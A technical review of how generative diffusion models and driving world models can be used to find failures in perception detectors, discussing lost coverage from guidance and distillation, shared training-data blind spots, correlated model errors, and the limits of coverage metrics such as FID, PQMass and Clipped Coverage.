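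Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, generated 256 images per prompt and estimated the chance that at least one of k images would pass an automatic check. This measure suits a search because the chance grows with k in the same way as the chance of seeing a rare scene at least once. For continuous scores, they used the expected best score among k images.

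With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a guidance setting of 7 scored best when the model generated one image per prompt. A setting of 3.5 scored higher after a few images, and generating without guidance eventually did too. Strong guidance had made the model more reliable on prompts it already handled, but it left more prompts without a single success. Moderate guidance isn't always harmful, since a setting of 3.5 scored best at every sample size with FLUX.1-dev on the same benchmark.

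Guidance doesn't change the network's weights, so a tester can lower w to get variety back, but will then have more bad images to sort out. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) reverses an older form of guidance, which uses a separate classifier, so that it pushes images away from what is typical of their class. It also adds a second term to keep them realistic. This raised recall on small ImageNet images without retraining.

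### Few-step distillation

A diffusion model may need 50 steps for each image, which is too slow for a simulator that must respond to a vehicle as it drives. Developers therefore use *distillation*, in which they train a faster *student* model to imitate the slow *teacher* in a few steps. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a general move towards distillation in generative simulation. *CausalDrive* (2026), a driving world model, reduces about 50 steps to between one and four, and *HorizonDrive* (2026) also produces a few-step student.

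Both use *distribution matching distillation*, which trains the student to minimise KL(student‖teacher), the reverse KL divergence. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this penalises the student for generating images that are unlikely under the teacher, but not for leaving out kinds of image altogether. In the truck example, a student that never generates trucks has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. CausalDrive adds a GAN-style discriminator to keep lane markings and other road textures sharp.

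In *TWIST*, Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) measured the loss of coverage in three students of the image model SDXL. For each of 128 prompts, they generated 32 images with the student and 64 with the teacher, then counted how many of the teacher's images lay close to the student's set. For comparison, they ran the same test on the teacher with fresh noise.

| Model | Steps | Recall of the teacher's images | ImageReward (predicted human preference) |
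|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (teacher) | 50 | 0.826 | 0.662 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 4 | 0.454 | 0.697 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 0.214 | 0.790 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 0.114 | 0.718 |

All three students scored higher than the teacher on ImageReward, so someone judging them by the look of single images would have preferred the models with the least coverage. Recall here is measured against the teacher's output, not real photographs, so it doesn't include whatever coverage the teacher had already lost.

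Wang and colleagues compared five student models with their teachers on four benchmarks. With one attempt per prompt, every student outperformed its teacher. With up to 256 attempts, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, which had learned to follow its teacher's path from noise to image in fewer steps instead of matching the teacher's distribution of results.

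To isolate the effect of the training objective, they then distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student with three different losses. The students trained with distribution matching or an adversarial loss lost coverage, while the one trained with MeanFlow, which learns the teacher's average path, finished above the teacher. In video models, too, distribution-matching students started ahead but fell behind as the number of samples grew. None of these experiments used a driving simulator, and the benchmarks measured whether images followed their prompts, which is only part of coverage. Still, the pattern held across several model families, which is good reason to suspect that a simulator distilled with distribution matching or an adversarial loss has also lost coverage.

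Much of the diversity that distillation removes can be recovered. Tang and colleagues took a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 and used the teacher for the first step. On a scale where 0 means that all images for a prompt are alike, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312. The teacher alone scored 0.269, so more diversity doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the teacher's distribution. Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues raised SDXL-Turbo's recall from 0.114 to 0.445 by changing only the starting noise and keeping the most varied good images from a larger pool. If a search doesn't need real-time speed, the simplest remedy is to run it on the teacher.

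### What remains for rare classes

*Generator recall*, the share of real examples that lie close to something the generator produces, reflects all these losses together. In *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025) measured it for Stable Diffusion on two collections with many rare classes. Recall was 0.15 for the plants and animals of iNaturalist and 0.14 for the bird species of CUB-200, so about 85% of the real photographs had no close match. Better-timed guidance, together with a real example image to steer generation, raised recall to 0.19 and 0.18.

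Rarity does not explain all of this. In the same work, a different diffusion model had a recall of 0.23 on ImageNet, and another had 0.19 on CIFAR-10, where every class is common. These figures also depend on how many images are compared and how closeness is measured, so they are more useful for comparing settings of one generator than for estimating how much of the world it covers.

### An early warning from 2022

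The clearest sign that such losses could affect a search for failures appeared early, in a footnote to *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022). Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal tested a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with pictures from Google's text-to-image model Imagen.

Their method begins with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." The program generates images, runs the classifier on them and records how often it fails. It groups the failures by incorrect label and by appearance, and a captioning model called Flamingo describes them. A caption might describe a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a green background. The program then uses the caption as a new prompt and measures the failure rate again. If the rate rises, the program tries the caption's sentences one at a time and drops adjectives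 to find a short description that still causes the failure.

| Prompt | Overall failure rate | Specific mistake | Rate of that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% |
| … with a green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee | 0.0014% |
| … on a flower | 4.11% | Bee | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% |
| … in a net | 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 1.73% |

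The failures also occurred in real photographs. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs for each of several queries from Google Image Search. The classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees and four of the crayfish in nets for chainlink fences. It made neither mistake on the photographs of ordinary flies and crayfish.

However, the program had to generate images until it had 20 examples of the specific mistake, which took 9.1 million images for the cat. At one image per second, that would take 105 days. The search also missed a worse case. When the researchers themselves put the cat in snow, the classifier labelled it a snow leopard five times as often as with the green background, and the overall failure rate was 8.15%.

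The footnote compares images generated from the plain prompts with real images from the ImageNet test set. On the real images, the classifier failed on 16% of the Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish. These rates are about 145, 17 and 19 times those on the generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator may produce "more canonical and conservative" images.

That is probably part of the answer, but other things could contribute:

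- The failure criteria may differ. On generated images, the researchers looked at the top three labels and counted only serious mistakes. In one check they accepted "spiny lobster" and "king crab" for a crayfish. They give no criterion for the real images, and if they required the exact label there, many harmless confusions would count.
- Some ImageNet labels are wrong, and some photographs show several objects but carry one label. Both make a classifier look worse than it is. Generated images have label errors too (Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts), but those would raise the failure rate on generated images and so narrow the gap.
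- The real sample may be small. All three percentages are multiples of 2, which would fit the 50 images per class in ImageNet's public validation set. Four failures among 50 flies would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. Even 2% is four times the rate on generated flies, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Applying one criterion to both sets and having people check the labels could settle the matter. Until then, the ratios are an upper-end estimate of how much easier the generated images were. They also come from a 2022 generator and can't be applied to a current one.

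Wiles and colleagues write that their search can show the presence of failures but "cannot prove their absence", and that the generator may lack coverage. In their example, ImageNet's training set contains a picture of a lawnmower falling from the sky, but a generator asked for a photograph of a lawnmower would almost never produce one. A generator can also produce striking rarities far too often. An estimated one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, yet nine of 100 generated ones were.

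### Questions for the generator's maker

A tester often gets a generator as a finished product and can't see how it was trained, but the maker can answer most of the questions below in an afternoon.

- What was the training objective, and did a later stage add an adversarial or distribution-matching loss? A diffusion model with such a stage can have the coverage problems of a GAN.
- How strong is the guidance, at which steps does it apply, and can the tester set w to 1? If the product hides this setting, the tester can't tell a scene the model never learned from one that guidance suppresses.
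- Is this a distilled model? If so, which loss produced it, and is the teacher available for slower searches?
- How many separate recordings of each safety-relevant kind of scene did the training data contain? A thousand frames of one overturned truck are still one truck. The maker should also say whether training gave rare kinds extra weight, since this can bring them back more often without adding any variations.
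- What did the data filters remove? Filters for image quality can delete night scenes, rain on the lens and motion blur, and content filters can delete crashes, which are scarce in driving logs anyway.
- Can the maker return the nearest training images for a generated scene? Without them, a tester can't distinguish a new variation from a copy.

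## Trace the data that the generator and the detector share

A detector tends to fail on the kinds of scene that had few examples in its training data. If the generator learned from the same recordings, the scenes it leaves out are the ones the detector is most likely to get wrong. A generator that covers 95% of scenes could show about 95% of the failures if the detector failed equally often on every kind of scene, but it will probably show fewer when the two models share data. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of scene that the generator doesn't produce and the detector doesn't handle because the data they share has few examples of it.

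### How 95% coverage can miss most failures

Suppose that a generator covers 95% of the scenes a car meets on the road, and that the detector fails on 1% of the covered scenes and 40% of the others. In 10,000 scenes there are then 295 failures:

| | Scenes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the generator | 9,500 | 95 |
| Not covered | 500 | 200 |

Even a perfect search can find only the 95 failures in covered scenes, or 32% of the total. If engineers fix all of them, the next search will find nothing, but the detector will still fail on one scene in fifty.

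In general, if c is the coverage and r is how many times as often the detector fails on uncovered scenes as on covered ones, then

share of failures that are expressible = c / (c + (1 − c) × r)

With r = 1, the share of failures that a search can reach equals the coverage. With r = 40, as in the example, the generator would have to cover 99.87% of scenes for a search to reach 95% of the failures. Covering half of the missing scenes would still raise the share from 32% to 49%.

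Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses a similar problem in software, where one AI model writes code and a related model checks it. The formula carries over to generators and detectors:

chance of a hidden failure = P(generator omits the scene) × P(detector fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the detector fails more often on the scenes the generator omits. In the example, the product is 0.05 × 0.0295, or about 0.15%, but hidden failures occur in 2% of scenes, 13.6 times as many. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind as a measure of dependence, where 1 means the two models fail independently.

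There is good reason to expect the covariance to be positive, though it doesn't have to be. It can't be negative if both chances rise with a common difficulty, such as scarcity in the training data.

Scarcity also limits what a team can gain by using separate recordings, which help a lot with moderately rare scenes but hardly at all with the rarest ones. If a kind of scene turns up three times, on average, in a dataset of a certain size, about 5% of such datasets will contain no example by chance. A generator and a detector that share one dataset will therefore both lack the scene 5% of the time. If each has its own dataset, both will lack it only 0.25% of the time. For a scene that turns up 0.1 times on average, both will lack it 90% of the time with a shared dataset and 82% of the time with separate ones.

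### What the two models can have in common

Many street-view generators and detectors learn from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short recordings made with six cameras around a car. *MagicDrive* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), *PerLDiff* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) and *DrivePTS* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) all trained their generators on the 700 recordings set aside for training. The detectors in these papers learned from the same 700. These recordings contain 28,130 labelled frames, but each recording supplies only about 40 of them, all from the same stretch of road.

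Gao and colleagues show two failures of their generator, MagicDrive, that have different consequences for a search. MagicDrive couldn't generate kinds of weather that don't occur in nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes had no examples of that weather to learn from either, so it may well share this blind spot. MagicDrive also generated nights that were too bright, which Gao and colleagues suspect is a general weakness of diffusion models. But nuScenes includes night driving, so the detector had examples to learn from and may not share this blind spot.

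All three generators also use the same ten object classes: car, bus, truck, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, construction vehicle, pedestrian, barrier and traffic cone. Testers can't request an object outside this list, such as a loose horse, and a detector with the same list couldn't report one. If a horse appeared in the background of a generated image anyway, the intended labels wouldn't include it, so the search wouldn't count the miss as an error.

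Two datasets can have the same gaps even if they share no frames. If one fleet recorded both, it drove in the same cities, under the same rules about when to drive, with the same cameras mounted at the same height. Both datasets will also contain few crashes, a form of survivorship bias. Switching from nuScenes to a private collection doesn't help if the detector team and the generator team both use that collection.

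Perception models can also shape a generator's training data. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a driving world model trained on about 40,000 ten-second clips. They used perception models to pick clips with many different road users and to label each object with a box and a class. If such a model overlooks an unusual vehicle, the clip is less likely to be picked. If the clip is picked anyway, the vehicle has no box, and the generator learns to treat it as part of the background. A new generator can therefore inherit an older detector's blind spot and carry it into the test of the next detector.

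A generator can also learn which things usually appear together. Wang and colleagues found that MagicDrive associated a row of parked cars with a straight road. When they added a side road to the map next to the parked cars, MagicDrive didn't draw it. A detector trained on the same frames could have learned the same association, and would then be weakest in scenes where it doesn't hold. DrivePTS weakens the association by learning roads and objects in alternating stages before combining them. It drew the side roads, as well as roads behind fences and construction barriers, a layout that nuScenes doesn't contain. A team can therefore remove some of these shared associations without collecting new data.

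The generator and the detector may also share pretrained parts. M4World receives a description of each object's appearance from SigLIP 2, a general image encoder. If SigLIP 2 encodes two different objects almost identically, a tester can't use that description to specify which one M4World should draw, and a detector built on the same encoder may also have trouble telling them apart. But pretraining on web images can fill gaps in driving data, so sharing an encoder isn't necessarily worse overall.

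The generator and the detector are most closely tied when the detector trains on the generator's output, which is one of the main uses of these generators. Adding MagicDrive images to the training data of the camera version of the BEVFusion detector raised its mean average precision (mAP) from 32.88 to 35.40. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects of the right class in the right place without false alarms. PerLDiff images raised the mAP of another detector, BEVFormer, from 28.97 to 31.66, almost as much as the same number of real images, which raised it to 32.20.

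These are real improvements, but they make the same generator less useful as a test. Suppose that in the earlier example, training on generated scenes halves the failure rate on covered scenes, from 1% to 0.5%, and doesn't change the rate on uncovered scenes. The detector now fails on about 248 of 10,000 scenes instead of 295, but the share of failures that the search can find drops from 32% to 19%.

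### Generators graded by detectors

Researchers often use a detector to grade the generator. They generate images from the boxes and maps of the nuScenes validation recordings, then run a detector trained on real nuScenes images on the results. The better the detector recovers the requested boxes, the higher the generator's score.

| Generator | Detector | mAP on generated images | mAP on real images |
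|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive (2023), 224×400 pixels | BEVFusion | 12.30 | 23.54 at the same size |
| MagicDrive (2023), 272×736 pixels | BEVFusion | 20.85 | 35.54 |
| PerLDiff (2024) | BEVFusion | 15.24 | 35.54 |
| PerLDiff (2024) | BEVFormer | 25.10 | 27.06 |
| DrivePTS (2026) | BEVFusion | 15.37 | 35.54 |

Testers have good reason to check generated images with a detector. If the generator ignores a request for a pedestrian, the label will be wrong and the search will report a failure that never happened. A detector can check hundreds of thousands of boxes in hours, and checking them by hand is expensive.

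A missed pedestrian lowers the score whether the generator drew the person badly or drew them well but hard to see. If the detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in real images and misses 20 who are mostly hidden behind parked cars, a perfectly faithful generator would score 80. Another generator might move the 20 hidden people into plain view and draw 10 of the others too badly to be detected. The detector would then find 90, so this generator would score higher because it removed the failures a search is meant to find.

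The figures in the table don't prove that this has happened. They are all below the scores on real images, so the generated objects were harder to detect overall, probably because many were badly drawn or in the wrong place. But we can't tell from an average whether the generator also made some difficult objects easier to detect. The scores also depend heavily on the detector. PerLDiff reaches 93% of the real score with BEVFormer and 43% with BEVFusion, although the two tests used different image sizes.

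The scores affect design choices. Zhang and colleagues tried several strengths for the part of PerLDiff that ties objects to their boxes. At the lowest strength, the images were closest to real ones by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. They chose a higher strength, which worsened the FID from 12.87 to 13.36 but raised BEVFormer's mAP from 22.30 to 25.10. That choice is sensible for producing training data with accurate labels, but a tester might have chosen a different strength.

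Cheng and colleagues replaced the detector with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They asked it, among other things, whether each object was of the requested kind and clearly discernible. This avoids relying on a model trained only on nuScenes, but it still favours objects that are easy to recognise. Only 74.6% of the objects in real videos were clearly discernible by this measure, so a generator that scored 100% would be producing objects that are easier to discern than those in real videos. The evaluation also skips objects whose shorter side is under 100 pixels, which excludes most distant pedestrians.

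A score better suited to testing would compare the detector's results object by object. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the real image but finds the generated one in the same box, the generator has made the pedestrian easier to detect, and its score should drop.

### The tree-hauling truck

Cheng and colleagues also give a clear example of a detector failing on a scene that was almost absent from its training data. The scene was a truck carrying whole trees, whose branches hide nearly all of the vehicle when it is seen from behind. The researchers knew of fewer than five clips of such a truck in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

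A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only one of 99 labelled boxes of tree-hauling trucks, a recall of 1.0%. It scored 66.7 mAP on ordinary traffic, so its general results did not reveal the problem.

They then adapted M4World to this kind of truck. Half of the adaptation clips showed the truck and half showed ordinary driving, so that the model could still generate ordinary driving afterward. They froze the original network and trained only a small add-on for a few hundred steps. With the adapted model they generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to the detector's training data. Recall rose to 69.7%, or 69 of the 99 boxes, and the score on ordinary traffic stayed practically the same, at 66.8.

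The experiment shows a blind spot in the detector but doesn't establish that the generator shares it. Cheng and colleagues write that training on general driving data "does not guarantee reliable controllability" for rare objects, but they give no results for the unadapted model on this truck, so it may or may not have been able to draw one from a good description. A version of M4World that starts from a given image did draw the truck without special adaptation, after someone edited the first frame to replace a bus with one. A search that can supply a starting image may therefore be able to produce the truck even if a search limited to text and boxes cannot.

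They also don't state how far the generator's 40,000 clips overlap with the detector's 50,000. For this truck it may not matter. Five clips in 200,000 hours is one in about 14 million, so a random sample of 50,000 would contain 0.0035 of them on average. Two completely separate samples would almost certainly both have none. (The real training clips were not a random sample, but selecting for dense traffic is unlikely to change this much.)

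The gain in recall is also hard to interpret. With so few known clips, the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of trucks, each in many frames, and the test clips may not be separate from the clips used to adapt the generator. There is also no comparison with a detector trained many times over on the few real clips. The 1.0% result from before the adaptation shares only the problem of the small number of trucks. It matters most to a tester, because someone had to notice this truck on the road before anyone could use the generator to produce it.

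### Separate teams, similar mistakes

One possible response is to buy the generator from another company. Software engineers proposed something similar in the late 1970s, which was to have several teams write the same program and to choose each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs. The calculated gain in reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

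If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. All the common faults the researchers had found at that stage involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was at fault. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

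Programs written by AI models also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more failed together in 429 cases, against 115 expected from independent failures. Diversity still helped, as the average number of failures in a million cases dropped from 387 to 131 when three programs voted.

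*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) provides similar evidence for image models that have to point to an object on a screen. When GPT-6.1 pointed to the wrong place, a second run of the same model chose the same place 83% of the time, while a different model did so 39% of the time. For Sonnet 5.5, a second run repeated the mistake 64% of the time and a different model 29% of the time. For Gemini 3.8, the figures were 73% and 48%. A different model therefore catches many more mistakes, but it still misses a large share.

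Two models can make the same mistakes even if they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, but also if both are accurate. The last result is discouraging for testers because it suggests that models' remaining mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In a small software study, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a model checking code in a fresh context caught more of 46 planted faults than the tests written by the model that produced the code. Using a checker from another provider brought no further improvement, so what the checker had seen mattered more in this study than who made it.

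### Why a generator may still draw what the detector misreads

All of these comparisons involve models or people doing the same task, but a generator and a detector do opposite tasks. The generator receives a box labelled "pedestrian" and has to fill it with suitable pixels, while the detector receives the pixels and has to find the box among thousands of places with no pedestrian.

Drawing a partly hidden person can be easier than detecting one. For a person behind an umbrella, the generator has to draw an umbrella with legs under it where the tester asked for one, while the detector has to recognize a person from the legs. Street recordings contain many half-hidden people, so both models have had examples, but the detector may still miss people that the generator has learned to draw well.

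*HiBug2* (2025) gives some support to this view. It sorts images into groups with common attributes and looks for those on which a model does worst. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors of different designs, but by only 31% among three image classifiers. It suggests that the detectors share failures because some objects are inherently hard to detect, while the classifiers' failures depend more on the distribution of the data. If that is right, many detector failures come from hard objects rather than missing examples, and a generator trained on the same data could produce them.

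A generator can also combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If it has learned rain from some recordings and traffic cones from others, it may be able to draw cones in the rain, a combination missing from the detector's training data. The side roads that DrivePTS draws are an example. Searches that use a generator do find failures, as Byun and Rayadurgam's did, although their VAE and classifier had both learned from handwritten digits.

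But the argument is weakest for the rarest scenes. Merger and Goldt's results suggest that a generator with one recording of an overturned truck will tend to copy it, and a detector trained on that recording will probably recognise the copy. With no recording at all, the generator may have nothing to combine, since training on trees and trucks doesn't guarantee that it can produce a truck that looks like a tree. The 86% overlap doesn't settle this either, because a benchmark can show which recorded scenes are hard but not which unrecorded scenes would cause failures.

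A search that uses a generator trained on the same data as the detector is likely to be good at finding failures caused by occlusion, distance, glare or odd combinations, but poor at finding those caused by things missing from the data. Which kind is more common on the road has to be measured.

### An experiment that could decide it

To answer this question, a team needs real scenes that neither model has trained on, sampled as evenly as possible from actual driving. For each scene, the team records whether the detector fails and whether the generator, run the same way as in the search, can produce a match. It then calculates r, the detector's failure rate on scenes the generator can't match divided by the detector's failure rate on scenes the generator can match. With the rates in the earlier example, 2,000 scenes would be plenty, because the detector would fail on about 40 of the 100 unmatched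 scenes and 19 of the 1,900 matched ones.

A general measure of agreement could be misleading here. *LAION-C* (2025) uses *error consistency*, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 when two observers agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If the generator counts as "right" whenever it can produce the scene, the earlier example gives κ = 0.48. The search would miss two thirds of the failures in that example, even though this value looks moderate. The ratio r is more useful because a tester can put it directly into the formula for the expressible share.

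A high r would confirm that the blind spots coincide but wouldn't show why. To separate shared data from shared difficulty, the team could split its recordings into two halves, A and B, so that no drive appears in both. It would train one generator and one detector on each half and measure r for all four generator-detector pairs. If r is higher for the pairs trained on the same half, shared recordings are the cause, and a separate dataset would help. If r is just as high when the halves differ, the cause is something common to both halves, such as general rarity, the choice of cities or the class list, and swapping recordings within the same fleet won't remove the shared blind spots.

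None of the studies above makes this measurement, though they come close. The street-view generator studies report average detector scores, M4World reports the detector's result on one rare vehicle, and the work on correlated errors compares models that do the same job. Ghanem likewise presents the idea that AI builders, defenders and testers share failures in software as an untested hypothesis. Until a team has measured r for its own pair of models, r = 1 is the most optimistic value it can reasonably assume.

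### Provenance checklist

A tester can trace much of the overlap from records before running any experiment. This check should cover every model in the search, including the validity filter and any model that labelled the training data. Even if the records show no overlap, the models may not fail independently, since the rarest scenes may be missing from every dataset.

| What to compare | Warning sign | What to do |
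|---|---|---|
| Lists of training recordings, by drive and not by frame | The generator and detector trained on the same drives | Retrain one of them without part of the shared drives, or add a generator trained on other data |
| Cities, seasons, sensors and recording rules | Different drives, but the same fleet and routes | List the conditions missing from both and test those with real or staged scenes |
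| Object classes | The two lists are identical | Add objects from outside the list and count it as a failure if the detector ignores them |
| Models that selected or labelled the generator's clips | An earlier version of the detector did it | Have people check a sample of the rejected clips and unlabelled objects |
| Pretrained weights and encoders | Both models use the same image encoder | Repeat part of the search with a generator built on a different one |
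| Generated images in the detector's training data | They came from the generator now used for testing, or from its teacher or student | Use a different generator for the test |
| The score used to choose the generator's settings | A detector trained on the same data gave the score | Compare detections object by object on real and generated versions of a scene |
| Layouts and first frames used in the search | They come from recordings the detector trained on | Take them from new drives, preferably in another city |

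## Measure coverage against real data

Training records can suggest which scenes a generator lacks, but to find out what it leaves out, a tester has to compare a large sample of its images with real ones. The sample should be generated with the same prompts, guidance and filters as the search. The quickest comparisons return a single number, and slower ones show which objects are missing.

### Why a realism score hides omissions

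Most papers on image generators report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on ImageNet turns every image into a list of numbers, its *features*. A program then fits one normal distribution to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, and calculates how far apart they are:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that FID combines the realism and variety of the images in a single number. A generator that draws everything slightly badly can therefore get the same FID as one that draws most scenes perfectly and omits the rest.

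Leaving out a rare kind of scene barely changes the score. If that kind makes up a share p of the real data, leaving it out shifts the mean by p times the distance between its mean and the mean of the other scenes, and the formula squares this shift. Leaving out 1% of scenes therefore adds only a ten-thousandth of the squared distance through the mean term, although the covariance term also adds something.

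*PQMass* (2024) measured a case like this using two sets of 24,000 real photographs from eight classes of CIFAR-10. It then replaced some of the photographs in one set with photographs of trucks, so that the other set represented the output of a generator that never draws trucks.

| Trucks in one set only | Share of the set | FID | PQMass statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17.66 | 100.4 |
| 30 | 0.125% | 17.77 | 100.6 |
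| 300 | 1.25% | 21.41 | 114.7 |
| 600 | 2.5% | 27.84 | 144.8 |
| 3,000 | 12.5% | 108.72 | 778.9 |

A tester who gets an FID of 17.77 can't know that it would have been 17.66 without the omission. The PQMass test has a known scale. It picks 100 reference images at random, assigns every other image to the nearest one and compares how many images from each set end up in each group. If the sets come from the same distribution, the statistic averages 99 and exceeds 123 about once in 20 runs. With 123 as the threshold, a single run would usually fail to detect 300 missing trucks, but not 600. *PQMass* also notes that a kind of image can always be too rare for any sample-based test to detect.

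### Recall, density and coverage

*Generator precision* and *generator recall* measure realism and variety separately. A program draws a ball in feature space around each image in the real and generated sets, just large enough to reach that image's kth nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

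Naeem and colleagues found that a few bad images can inflate recall. A generated image that looks like nothing else has no close neighbours, so its ball is huge and may take in real images that the generator can't draw. They proposed two measures that use only the balls around real images:

- *Density* is the average number of real balls that each generated image falls into, divided by k.
- The *coverage score* is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

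Suppose that each image has a single feature and k is 1. The real images show ordinary traffic at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and overturned trucks at 10 and 11. The generator produces ordinary traffic at 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 and a meaningless blob at 20. Every ball has a radius of 1 except the blob's, which has a radius of 17.6 and so contains both trucks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | All 6 real images lie in a generated ball | 100% |
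| Coverage score | 4 of 6 real balls contain a generated image | 67% |
| Precision | 3 of 4 generated images lie in a real ball | 75% |
| Density | (2 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 | 1.5 |

Recall is perfect even though the generator never drew a truck. Density is above 1 even though one image in four is useless.

With large, equal numbers of real and generated images, a perfect generator has an expected coverage score of 1 − 1/2^k, because some of the balls around real images contain no generated image by chance. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which gives an expected score of 96.9%.

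The same formula shows that coverage can fail to detect when very rare scenes are missing. Suppose the reference set contains one overturned truck and the generator never draws any. With k = 5, the truck's ball must reach five images of ordinary traffic, so some generated traffic will probably fall inside it too. The truck then counts as covered 96.9% of the time, exactly as often as with a perfect generator. If the set contains five overturned trucks that resemble each other more than anything else, each still counts as covered about half the time. The set needs at least six such trucks to detect reliably from the score that the generator draws none.

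### Clipped Coverage and the missing trucks

The coverage score doesn't change if one generated image or a hundred fall inside a ball. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count them instead, up to a limit of k:

raw score = average over real images of min(generated images in the ball / k, 1)

*Clipped Coverage* converts the raw score into 1 − x, where x is the share of useless images that would produce the same raw score in a set of otherwise real images. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the generator covers the data as well as a mixture of 70% real images and 30% noise would. A GAN that generates chest X-rays scored 0.03.

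Salvy and colleagues also repeated the truck experiment, with 20,000 images in each set and trucks only in the real one. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew. They report that the smallest share detected was 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one image. They followed the PQMass protocol, which expresses the number of trucks as a fraction of the truck class. If they mistook those fractions for percentages, the smallest share was 25 trucks, or 0.125% of the real set.

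In practice, a tester couldn't count on detecting such a small omission. Given the calibration, leaving out 0.125% of the data should lower the score by about 0.00125, but in another of their tests the score had a standard deviation of up to 0.008 between samples of 50,000 images. The truck experiment also had a version without trucks for comparison, while a tester with a finished generator has no such baseline. The missing scenes would have to make up a few percent of the data to be noticeable in a single measurement.

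Clipped Coverage can also rise while rare scenes remain missing. When Salvy and colleagues moderately truncated a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the score rose because the generator covered common bedrooms more thoroughly. The score fell only under stronger truncation, which left many real images with no generated image nearby. Guidance similarly raised the score of an ImageNet diffusion model without covering the images the model had missed. A tester should therefore list and look at the real images that score zero, which is more useful than relying on the average.

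### A critique of all these measures

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that every current measure of realism or diversity is flawed. They tested six pairs of measures on simple artificial data for which they knew what a good measure should do. In one check, they removed nine of ten clusters from the generated data. The coverage score passed 13 of the 30 criteria for diversity measures, and no other diversity measure passed more. Recall passed nine. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can help to rank generators but can't establish whether a generator is good enough.

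In one of their checks, which closely resembles a tester's problem, the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others, and all six diversity measures failed to respond properly. Most of them add up differences over all dimensions, so the many that match hide the one that differs. A street scene missing one small object may well have the same effect. The number of real images also affected every measure, in many cases even at around 10,000 images, so a tester should compare generators only on samples of the same size.

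One objection is that artificial data prove little about photographs, but Räisä and colleagues expect real data to contain several of these difficulties at once. They accept that a measure can be useful without being perfect, but a single one of these difficulties can make a score uninformative.

Clipped Coverage is a direct reply to the critique. On the same benchmark it met 14 of the 30 criteria, one more than the ordinary coverage score. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures. In one case the score was 0.947 and the benchmark required 0.95. In another, the benchmark counted it as a failure when the score fell after the generator added invented kinds of image, although fewer images were then left to cover the real kinds. These objections are fair, but Clipped Coverage also failed the check with one differing dimension, and nobody has given a good reason to discount that failure.

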